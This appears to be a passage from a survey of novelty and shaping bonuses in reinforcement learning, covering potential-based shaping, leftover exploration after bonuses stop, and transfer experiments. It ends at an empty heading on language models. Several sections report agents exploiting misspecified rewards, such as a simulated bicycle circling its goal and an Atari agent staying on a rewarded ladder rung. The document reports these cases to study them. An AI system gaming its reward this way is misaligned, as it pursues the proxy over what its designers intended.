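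F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the path goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses its action, so nothing it does can change this total. The bonus lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

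For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and states A and B have potentials of 0 and 10. Moving from A to B earns a reward of 9, and moving back brings a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9, and the round trip earns nothing. Without the penalty for leaving B, an agent can gain reward by going in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a simulated bicycle that earned reward for getting closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

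Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, it can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't have this form, because it rewards the agent for entering an unfamiliar state and subtracts nothing when the agent leaves. The bonus also depends on the agent's history, while the potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the state.

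In tasks that end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, so the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

### Converting a novelty bonus, and what it costs

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to give novelty bonuses the cancelling form. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode, then subtracts them all. To offset discounting, it subtracts 1/γᵏ times any bonus received k steps before the end, so the discounted total is zero whatever the agent did. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions, which holds for counts and RND but not for empowerment.

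A bonus that adds up to zero over an episode can still encourage exploration, because unfamiliar states look valuable until the agent's value estimates reflect the deduction at the end. However, that large deduction can make states the agent reaches late in the episode look bad, and those are often the ones worth exploring. A normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

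Forbes and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus depended on how often the agent had visited a state in the current episode. The table shows the results for the largest bonus they tried.

| Agent | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
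| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM without normalization | did not converge | 634.7 |
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |

In a setup with a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, the agent with no bonus could learn the task and ended up with the shortest episodes. Agents trained with the ordinary bonus converged faster there than those trained with PBIM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy environments the agent may learn about the repayment before it solves the task, and then stop exploring too soon.

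PBIM fails in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus received 100 steps before the end of an episode leads to a penalty 2.7 times its size, and one received 1,000 steps before the end leads to a penalty about 23,000 times its size. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried PBIM with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent never scored a point.

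Subtracting each bonus sooner avoids the explosion. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalized PBIM so that the designer can choose the delay before the subtraction. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored significantly less than one with ordinary RND. A bonus that is subtracted soon after it is given leaves the agent little incentive to explore.

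The 2025 paper also tested reducing the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training, which preserves the best policy because only the task reward remains in the end. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agent seems to have still needed the bonus to keep scoring, even though the best policy for the task doesn't depend on it.

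Forbes and colleagues then proposed ADOPS, a method that corrects the bonus only where needed. It estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, then lowers the bonus when it would make an action that is worse for the task look good and raises it when it would discourage a better one. A version that gradually introduced this correction outscored ordinary RND over 20 runs of each. The method's guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training. Bahrpeyma notes that ADOPS also has an advantage over methods based on repayment, which work only for tasks with episodes.

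Lidayan and colleagues have a different objection to taking the bonus back at the end of an episode. They argue that what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next, so its value shouldn't be cancelled. They instead define a potential over the agent's whole training history, such as the number of different states it has visited so far. This number never falls, and it has an upper limit. Eventually it has almost no room left to rise, and from then on it can make a policy look at most slightly better than the policy really is.

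One test of the idea used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than an ε-greedy agent and still settled on the right one. An agent with a bonus for varied choices kept switching between the right lever and others. In another test, a car had to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. Rewarding its distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using its greatest distance so far as the potential helped it reach the goal sooner.

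### Novelty and shaping bonuses in accounts of dopamine

Neuroscientists have used the same two kinds of bonus to explain how brains respond to novelty. In a standard account, dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or receives:

δ = r + v(next moment) − v(now)

Here v is the predicted future reward. The signal is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, without the discounting and the choice between actions. But dopamine cells also respond to new sights and sounds that predict no reward, and the response fades over repeated trials. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, compare two explanations. The first is a novelty bonus, which adds a quantity n to the reward r. The second is a shaping bonus, which adds a potential φ to the prediction v, so the signal contains φ(next moment) − φ(now).

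The two explanations differ in when dopamine activity should dip. With a shaping bonus, a burst is followed by a dip on the first trial, because the potential rises and then falls. With a novelty bonus, there is only a burst at first, and any dip has to develop through learning. Recordings from a dopamine cell in a cat show a burst and then a dip in response to a new tone, but they don't clearly show how the dip developed over the first trials, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

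Kakade and Dayan also explain how learning affects each bonus. A novelty bonus distorts the animal's predictions by making states that lead to something new look rewarding, which can harm behaviour if the bonus fades too slowly. A fixed shaping bonus has no such lasting effect, because the learned part of the prediction falls until it exactly offsets the potential. The signal then disappears even though the bonus remains. Optimistic initialization, which starts the values high, is equivalent to a fixed shaping bonus and so is also harmless in this way.

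### Means mixed in with ends

Even a small uncorrected bonus left in the reward can do substantial harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows this using an environment with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large reward M. The agent has to pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. It usually has to wait there a long time before it can move on, but it can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

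Suppose M is 100 and the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer then gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 5, because it leads to something good. The cycle then earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy is now to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result.

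The paper proves this for any reward that mixes the true reward with the value of each state. However small the share of value, the best policy for the mixture is the worst policy for the true reward, provided that M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this environment, but according to the paper, others should also be vulnerable if the agent can't often return to states with high reward and can easily return to states with high value but below-average reward.

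*Montezuma's Revenge* has both features when the reward comes from a network trained on human judgements. The paper describes a 2018 experiment in which such a network gave high reward for climbing a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

A state's value can serve as a potential without doing this damage, and Ng and colleagues suggested using it as Φ(s). An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would then earn a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ at each step, which is slightly negative when Φ is positive.

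A novelty bonus also rewards a means, but unlike the reward in the example, it normally shrinks when the agent stays in one place. Suppose the Nth visit to the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 plus a count bonus of 6/√N. The first visit still gives 5, but from the tenth visit on, each visit gives less than the 0.97 per step available from the full cycle. A lifelong count bonus therefore removes this trap after a few visits.

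The trap can persist if the bonus doesn't fade. A prediction-error bonus continues when outcomes are random, and the novelty reward in the study by Gruaz and colleagues never falls to zero for an agent that keeps moving around. An episodic bonus resets every episode, so it can favour detours throughout training. In the grid world with the key, which used an episodic bonus, the agent with the ordinary bonus learned to reach the goal, but its episodes were still about 20% longer than those of the agent whose bonus cancelled out.

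## What remains in the agent's values and policy when the bonus stops

What an agent keeps from a novelty bonus depends on how the bonus stops. The bonus can fade as the agent's surroundings become familiar, the designer can set it to zero while training continues, or training can end, which freezes the policy's weights.

Novelty bonuses don't always fade during training, though designers usually count on it. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) tracked the average RND bonus on two simulated robot tasks and found that it did not fall to zero on either. In one of them, a large maze for a four-legged robot, the bonus rose during training. Freezing a policy at the end of such a run would preserve whatever behavior the bonus was still reinforcing.

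### Leftover values in a table

Suppose that novelty bonuses have raised the Q-value of some action to 0.5. The action brings no task reward and ends the episode, so without the bonus it is worth nothing. The designer switches the bonus off and training continues with a step size of 0.1. Each further try moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero:

Q ← Q + 0.1 (0 − Q) = 0.9 Q

The estimate falls to 0.17 after ten tries and 0.003 after fifty. If the agent never tries the action again, it stays at 0.5.

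Bootstrapping can make the decay much slower. Suppose the action instead leaves the agent in the same state, where it can take the action again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update moves the estimate towards 0.99 Q rather than zero, so each try removes only a thousandth of the estimate.

| Further tries | Action ends the episode | Action leads back to the same state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
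| 10 | 0.174 | 0.495 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.476 |
| 700 | 0.000 | 0.248 |

Whether a greedy agent makes these tries depends on the value of its other actions. If another action is reliably worth 0.3, the agent takes the episode-ending action five times, until that action's estimate drops to 0.295, then switches to the other. If the alternative is worth 0.8, the agent never takes the episode-ending action, whose estimate stays at 0.5 without affecting behaviour.

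A frozen agent can't correct anything. With estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, it will choose the worthless action every time.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, raise the same objection to adding bonuses to the reward. The bonus for reaching a new area "persists in the estimate of Q", and lowering its weight affects only future rewards. They warn that agents may explore too much or get stuck moving between neighbouring states. When they stopped both the bonus and learning in small table-based problems, the performance of agents trained on the combined reward collapsed.

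Their solution is to learn two sets of values, Q from the task reward and U from the bonuses, and to choose the action with the highest Q + κU. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) had already suggested this. Setting κ to zero stops the exploration immediately. But if Q bootstraps from the actions that the exploring agent would take next, it estimates how much task reward the agent will earn while it continues to explore. Q then needs further training before it can accurately estimate what the agent will earn after it stops exploring.

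### What shared weights change

In a neural network, generalization can change the value left by a bonus even if the agent doesn't revisit the state, so that value may fade, persist or grow. Rashid and colleagues showed with small networks that such changes are hard to predict.

A network can also generalize leftover value to states the agent has never seen. If closed doors often led to bonuses during training, the network may assign a high value to a closed door in a new building. A table has no entry for that door, so it can't make this error.

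Algorithms such as PPO store action probabilities directly in a policy. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. If the bonus is off and every route through a region leads to the same task reward equally soon, no route is better than another, so training does not consistently change the agent's preference among them. The agent could therefore keep favoring the route that was once novel, even in places it visits often, although random drift or an added reward for varied actions might weaken that habit.

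Deleting the bonus value head from a frozen RND agent would not change its behaviour, including any exploration it had learned. RND's separate value heads help to train the policy, but the policy chooses the actions.

### Why seeking novelty takes memory

A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it can't seek novelty as such when that observation doesn't show what is new. Suppose an agent with such a policy stands at a junction between two corridors, one of which it has already explored. Seeking novelty means taking the other one. But the junction looks the same whichever corridor the agent has explored, so the policy must give the same action probabilities in both cases.

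During training, the same agent may appear to seek novelty very well. It goes left until the bonus there shrinks and the updates lower the value of going left, then it starts going right. These weight updates serve as the agent's memory of where it has been, so once the designer freezes the weights, the agent keeps whichever preference it had at that moment.

A policy without memory can still keep a liking for particular places, or for kinds of object that used to be new. An agent that learned to go through closed doors would explore a new building quite effectively, since closed doors there do lead to unseen rooms. To tell the difference, a researcher could let the doors close again behind the agent. An agent that only likes doors would go back through the same ones. (If opened doors stayed open, the agent could see where it had been, and it would need no memory of its own.)

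Memory makes some novelty-seeking possible. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, carries information from one step to the next and can in principle keep track of what the agent has seen. Designers usually clear this information at the start of each episode, so a frozen agent of this kind could seek what it hasn't yet seen in the current episode but would have no record of what it saw in earlier ones.

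In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent agent in 21-by-21-cell mazes with an episodic bonus and no task reward. Every episode had a new maze, so preferring particular places would not have helped. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often for dozens of steps, to reach somewhere unexplored. However, it was still earning the bonus and received the latest bonus as an input, so the result doesn't show how much of this behaviour the agent could have produced from memory alone.

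### Giving the policy a record of its visits

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) argue that count bonuses make training harder because they depend on visit counts the agent can't see. The same step into the same room can therefore bring a different reward at different times. They compare this to a reward that depends on whether the step number is odd or even, which an agent can't exploit unless it knows which it is.

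The SOFE method (Stationary Objectives for Exploration) gives the policy the statistics used to compute the bonus. In a maze, for example, the agent receives its usual view of the map and a second grid with the visit count of every cell. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes, and the agent can plan for it like any other reward.

In one maze, the agent needed 75 well-chosen moves to reach the goal. In tests with six runs each, PPO, PPO with an LSTM, and A2C came close to the best possible score only when they received the counts. The LSTM could have learned to keep counts, but providing them still helped. Results were more mixed on a version of the grid with the hidden chest. With 30 rows and columns, DQN with SOFE averaged 0.42 out of about 1, while the best version of a method with separate exploring and task policies averaged 0.10. With 14 rows and columns, the separate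 policies did better, averaging 0.95 against 0.78 for DQN with SOFE.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave a false record to PPO agents that had learned to explore without task reward. The record showed visits to every cell but one, and the agents went to that cell. They had learned to head for whatever the record marked as unvisited. A preference for particular places can't explain the result, because the researchers chose the cell. A frozen policy could keep heading for cells marked as unvisited without earning any bonus. The paper shows example paths but gives no success rate.

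Removing the bonus from the reward would therefore not be enough to stop such an agent from seeking novelty. The designer would also have to change the agent's input, for instance by marking every cell as visited.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026) tested the other possibility, in which the agent has memory but receives no novelty signal as input. In its MysteryPath task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. The study compared six kinds of network trained with and without E3B, an episodic bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. The table gives averages for five of them over ten runs of 20 million steps.

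| Network | Success without a bonus | Success with E3B |
|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| No memory | 6.2% | 0.2% |

The bonus made the agent without memory worse, presumably because it encouraged steps off the path, and that agent could learn nothing from them within the episode. Some kinds of memory were much more useful than others, and the LSTM gained very little.

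In another version, the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. Without a bonus, every network stopped succeeding, and the agents stayed in cells they had learned were safe. E3B brought GatedDeltaNet's success rate back to 58%. NovelD, a second episodic bonus, did equally well even though its bonus per step was less than a third of the penalty. This suggests that the bonus did not have to outweigh the penalty to get the agent exploring again.

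These results show that a bonus and a good memory work well together, but they don't show that the agents learned to seek novelty. Success requires remembering the path, and the study did not examine whether the networks also remembered which cells they had already seen. It also did not remove the bonus from a trained agent to see whether the agent kept exploring.

### Losing the way back to the frontier

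A network's optimism about unfamiliar places may also disappear too easily. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes novelty bonuses as a resource that the agent consumes, and gives the example of an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent enters the west maze first by chance and explores half of it, using up the bonuses along the way. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, which has fresh bonuses, and it explores that one completely. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the path to it no longer does. Training on the east maze may also have overwritten what the network learned about how to get there.

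Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. They argue that letting the bonuses grow back would not solve it, because the agent could repeat the same cycle indefinitely. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a similar explanation, in which the network can't maintain the right Q-value for a distant area it no longer visits.

A table would be less vulnerable because the entries along the western path would keep the values they got from bootstrapping. Once the agent had exhausted the east maze, those values would draw it back. A table therefore preserves useful optimism for the same reason it preserves outdated optimism, and a network may lose both.

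Go-Explore avoids the problem by storing promising states in an archive. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific information, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. When the archive also used the player's position, room, level and keys, the average was 1.7 million.

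These scores are only indirect evidence of detachment, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. Go-Explore was also designed to prevent derailment, in which random exploratory actions keep an agent from reaching a state it is heading for. In a test with a simulated robot arm, an agent with a count bonus never put an object on the right shelf in a billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute that failure mainly to derailment. In all 20 runs the agent discovered how to get the gripper around the object, but in 18 of them it did so at most a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, despite the high bonus for grasping.

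The RND agents stopped seeking out objects that had become familiar, and Forbes and colleagues' agent stopped scoring as its bonus shrank. These agents also show no lasting tendency to seek novelty, but they were still training and so could have unlearned one.

### Never Give Up and its zero setting

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave their agent, Never Give Up (NGU), a bonus meant never to fade, so that it would keep exploring. NGU stores a summary of each observation from the current episode. The less a new observation resembles the stored ones, the larger the episodic bonus. NGU then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, based on the RND error. As the environment becomes familiar over many episodes, the factor falls to 1, but the episodic bonus remains.

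A bonus like this leaves the designer with a permanently distracted agent. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the exploratory behaviour is encoded in the value function and "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore give the network the bonus weight β as an input and train it on 32 different weights, from 0 to 0.3. For each weight, the network learns the values that are right for an agent whose reward is

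task reward + β × bonus

The designer turns exploration off by setting the input β to 0 and having the agent act greedily. Experience collected at the exploratory settings of β trains useful skills into the shared network weights, while the policy for β = 0 learns to pursue only the task reward.

The next table compares the same learning algorithm trained without a bonus, trained with a single policy that always receives the bonus, and trained with all 32 bonus weights but run with the weight set to zero. The scores are averages over three runs of 35 billion frames.

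| Game | No bonus | Bonus always on | 32 weights, run at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |

In *Pong*, the bonus severely lowered the single policy's score, and the zero setting recovered almost all of the loss. In *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, however, the zero setting did much worse than an agent trained without a bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning about the bonus interfered with learning the task, since both used the same weights. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory setting scored higher than the zero setting. Scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which means passing up some immediate rewards, and the zero setting had trouble learning to do this.

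### Agent57 and its successors

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the interference in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells with a randomly placed coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. With a bonus weight β of 0, the agent should go straight to the coin, but with a large enough β it should visit every other cell first. When one network had to learn both policies, the β = 0 policy increasingly failed to collect the coin as the largest β rose. Using separate networks for the task reward and the bonus made the agent far more robust to this.

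Agent57 therefore computes its values as

Q = Q(task) + β × Q(bonus)

Both networks also receive the chosen setting as input, so dropping the second term is not enough to turn exploration off. If the input stayed at the most exploratory setting, the first network would still estimate the task reward of an agent that goes on exploring. At the zero setting, it estimates the task reward of an agent that pursues only that reward.

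Agent57 also learns how much exploration a game needs. At the start of each episode, a simple selection program picks a bonus weight and a discount factor, favouring combinations that recently earned more task reward. In some games, such as *Gravitar*, the program began with exploratory settings and later switched to ones focused on the score. Agent57 was the first agent trained by reinforcement learning to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, though it needed 78 billion frames for *Skiing*. Ecoffet and colleagues note that these tests used mostly deterministic versions of the games, which are easier.

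Later agents needed much less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 after 90 billion frames with a newer agent, MEME, after 200 million. MEME scored higher in *Asterix*, with about 862,000 points to Agent57's 763,000, but lower in *Alien*, with about 41,000 to Agent57's 253,000.

The zero setting changes which policy the agent follows, but the exploring policies are still in the weights, and a different input would bring them back. High scores at the zero setting also don't rule out some leftover novelty-seeking, since an agent can take small detours and still beat a human player.

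### Training a separate policy for the task

EIPO, the method of Chen and colleagues that adjusts the bonus weight by comparing an exploring policy with one trained on task reward alone, starts from a constraint. The exploring policy should maximize task reward plus bonus, but only if it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so the task policy stands in for it. The exploring policy's reward is

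(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

EIPO raises α when the exploring policy falls behind on task reward. If α is 9, a point of bonus is worth a tenth of a point of task reward. On the map with randomly placed red dots, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, while the agent was looking for task reward. It rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the reward.

However, α reduces the bonus's share of the reward without bringing it to zero. To remove the bonus entirely, a designer would have to run the task policy instead. Even that policy may keep traces of exploration, because it shares its image-processing layers with the exploring policy and EIPO's updates discourage the two from acting very differently. Chen and colleagues measured scores but did not measure how the task policy behaves in unfamiliar places.

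Other methods separate the two policies more completely. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) lets one policy explore for the bonus and trains another on the same experience, using only the task reward. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* likewise trains a separate task policy on the explorer's data. The retraining greatly improved performance, according to the paper partly because it removed the bonuses that had failed to fade.

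That retraining also requires a pessimistic algorithm, one that assigns low values to actions the data don't cover. Otherwise, generalization and overestimation can give untried actions high values, even when the policy being trained has never received a bonus.

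## Experiments with exploring agents that no longer receive a bonus

The most direct way to test a novelty bonus's lasting effect on an agent is to freeze the agent's policy, put the agent in a new environment and watch what it does. Any exploring must then come from its weights and memory. Most researchers who have done this wanted to know whether an agent can learn exploration once and then reuse the skill.

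### Curiosity about keys and doors

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents to explore several small worlds without any task, then tested them in others. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), gives this reward at every step:

reward = 1 / (N(state) + N(change))

N(state) is the number of times the agent has been in the state it arrives in. N(change) is the number of times it has seen the change its action makes to its surroundings. The software computes this change by comparing panoramic views from before and after the action. The reward is high only when both counts are low. It is 1/2 if both are 1, but at most 1/100 if either is 99. In a small room with a key, picking up the key earned the highest reward, whereas a bonus based on states alone favoured walking into the corners.

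If the counts only grew, the reward would shrink towards zero. With no task reward, every policy would then be equally good. C-BET therefore resets each count with a probability of 0.001 per step.

Resetting the counts at the start of every episode would cause a different problem. Suppose each episode starts at A. From there the agent can go to B and then alternate between B and C, or it can go to D and stay there. If the reward is 1/N, the steps B, C, B, C earn 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, while four steps at D earn about 2.1, so the agent would never visit D. With random resets, counts usually carry over from earlier episodes, so the rewards at B and C shrink until going to D earns more.

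The agents trained in three worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The layout changed every episode. Each agent saw only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it and had an LSTM for memory. Before training the policies on any task, Parisi and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes in ten worlds. They describe seven of the ten as new, although their list of environments implies eight. In three of the new worlds, the key was hidden in a box, which the agents had never encountered.

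C-BET's policy kept picking up, putting down and opening things, in more different ways than any other policy. It also reached the goal most often, with some success in all ten worlds, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. A policy trained with an ordinary count bonus succeeded mainly in worlds like those it had trained in. Policies trained with RND, prediction error or RIDE (a bonus for actions that greatly change the agent's learned features) behaved almost at random.

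Parisi and colleagues explain that these last three bonuses depend on networks that learned the simple, predictable worlds very quickly, so the bonuses vanished before the agents had time to learn to explore. If so, the agents with near-random policies didn't lose their novelty-seeking, because they probably never learned it.

The comparison also favoured C-BET because it was the only method with random resets. The count bonus had no resets, RIDE restarted its visit counts every episode, and the paper describes no resets for RND or prediction error. Further tests suggest that resets don't explain C-BET's lead over the count bonus. After training in all three worlds, C-BET still transferred well without resets, while the count agent still failed to generalize with them. The paper reports no such test for RND or prediction error, so agents trained with those bonuses might have kept exploring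 more if the bonuses had lasted longer.

### Novelty, or a liking for objects

These results don't show that C-BET's agent was seeking novelty. The test counted only interactions that produced a new change, so repeatedly lifting and dropping the same key earned little credit. But an agent drawn to keys, doors and boxes, even familiar kinds, would also score well in worlds full of them. Parisi and colleagues wanted to teach something like this attraction to familiar kinds of object, and give the example of a person who has pressed hundreds of doorbells and still feels drawn to press another. It resembles the liking for closed doors described in the previous section.

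A version of the noisy-TV problem shows how a bonus can leave a specific habit. In a world of empty rooms, a ball changed colour at random whenever the agent used the "drop" action, wherever the agent was. After training there, a count agent with resets chose "drop" for 22.2% of its actions, compared with 5.6% after training without the ball. For C-BET, the share was 12.8% with the ball and 6.0% without it. A frozen policy with this habit would probably keep using "drop" in worlds without such a ball, where the action does nothing unless the agent is carrying something.

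The habit didn't necessarily make an agent worse. In the ten test worlds, C-BET's success rate fell slightly, from 11.4% to 9.8%, but the count agent's rose from 9.7% to 17.9%. The count agent had learned to spend 29% of its actions opening and closing things without the ball, but with the ball it spent only 7% that way and moved around more.

In Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes, the agents could only move forward or turn, so a preference for objects can't explain the results. They trained in one apartment and then explored seven unfamiliar scenes with no further learning. C-BET's policy visited more than twice as many different positions as any other policy. In many scenes, the other trained policies covered less ground than random actions did. However, an agent could cover a lot of ground by walking straight ahead and turning at walls, without remembering where it had been.

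Parisi and colleagues also trained the MiniGrid agents on tasks, but they kept the exploring policy fixed. The agent added two scores for each action, one from the exploring policy and one from a new network that learned from task reward alone. The probability of an action was proportional to e raised to the sum of its scores. If the exploring policy scored "open" 2 points above "forward" and the new network scored them equally, the agent would choose "open" about 7.4 times as often as "forward".

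Task training can outweigh such a preference but can't erase it, and the preference remains where the task reward favours neither action. The preference helped in most of the test worlds, where the agents started close to the best policy. But Parisi and colleagues warn that it could also draw an agent to harmful objects, and they suggest fading out the explorer's scores when exploration conflicts with the task.

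### Exploring unseen levels

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, rewarded agents for seeing as many different things as possible within an episode. At each step, the software compared the current screen with earlier screens from the same episode:

reward = log(distance to a nearby earlier screen)

"Nearby" here means similar in appearance. The reward is high when even the most similar earlier screens look quite different from the current one. The bonus is episodic, so it doesn't fade as training goes on. The agents had a recurrent memory to keep track of where they had been.

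Zisselman and colleagues trained exploring agents on 200 levels of each of three games from Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically. They then measured how much the agents' scores fell on unseen levels, and did the same for agents trained on task reward.

| Game | Fall in score, trained for varied states | Fall in score, trained for task reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 1.7% | 38.8% |
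| *Jumper* | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| *Miner* | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns measure different things, because each kind of agent was scored on the reward it had trained for. A small fall in score could also mean that an agent was equally bad on both sets of levels. To rule this out, Zisselman and colleagues compared the explorers with hand-written exploration programs and found that the explorers' training scores were nearly as good as possible. Memory doesn't explain the difference either. The agents trained on task reward had none, but adding it made their results on new levels worse.

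Zisselman and colleagues' intuition is that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal can memorize what to do in each training level, while an agent learning to explore has less to memorize because the best way to explore a level doesn't depend on where the reward is. They leave open whether exploration also transfers when the rules of the environment change.

Good exploration in *Maze* is imperfect evidence of novelty-seeking. The hand-written program for that game follows the wall on one side, which takes it through every corridor of a maze without loops. It needs to know which way it is facing but not which corridors it has visited. A network that had learned a similar rule would explore new mazes very well without seeking what was unfamiliar. A researcher could test whether an agent uses such a rule or seeks novelty by giving it a false memory of its visits, much as Creus Castanyer and colleagues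 did with false visit counts.

In one example from *Maze*, the explorer visited every place it could reach except the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent could earn no more bonus after that and had learned to avoid it. A frozen agent that still avoids the goal gets no task reward. However, this agent had never received any task reward, so its behaviour doesn't show that it preferred novelty to something else it had been trained to seek.

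The explorer was still useful for the task. In the full method, ExpGen, ten networks trained on task reward each propose an action. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the frozen explorer takes over for a random number of steps. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method, which in effect acted at random when its networks disagreed. ExpGen also outperformed a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

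An explorer trained with RND seems to have been less useful in the same set of games. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) had one explore for up to 200 steps at the start of each training episode before the main agent took over. In 11 of 16 games, this made no significant difference to the main agent's results on new levels. They suspect that the explorer was poor at finding varied states, though they did not measure this directly. Results seemed to improve in three games, all of which have scenes that change a lot even if the player barely moves.

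### Bonuses used only during training

In some methods, the bonus helps the agent learn how to explore for the sake of a task. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents one such method, HyperX. It uses meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent's policy receives the state of the environment and an estimate of the current task, much like the ideal explorer in the BAMDP framework.

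HyperX adds two bonuses during meta-training. One uses RND to reward unfamiliar combinations of state and task estimate, which encourages the agent to try different ways of exploring. At first the task estimates are too inaccurate for this to help, so the other bonus encourages the agent to collect the data it needs to improve the estimates. HyperX learned nearly ideal exploration on sparse-reward tasks where earlier methods failed or adapted poorly.

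An agent trained with a novelty bonus may explore a new task without one even if it doesn't value novelty. Exploring also helped it earn task reward during training, and task reward alone can teach an agent to explore.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) tested agents that had trained with an episodic count bonus but no longer received it. The agents learned five MiniGrid tasks in sequence and then encountered all five again. The table shows average success rates over 20 runs for five of the ten training methods.

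| Training method | No bonus | Bonus in training only |
|---|---|---|
| A new network for each task | 37% | 30% |
| One network for all tasks | 59% | 65% |
| One network, with a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks rely on | 49% | 23% |
| A network with a design meant to keep it able to learn | 39% | 71% |
| An archive of varied policies for each task | 71% | 68% |

Average success was higher with the bonus for six of the ten methods and lower for the other four, though some differences were within the margin of error. Lillo and Cheney conclude that an agent can't always reuse the extra behaviours it learns from a bonus.

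Removing the bonus doesn't change a frozen policy's weights, so the test measures the effects of having trained with it. Where success was lower, the agents may have kept making detours, or they may have learned the tasks less well. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and the study didn't measure how strongly the agents preferred unfamiliar states.

### Novelty rewards for language models

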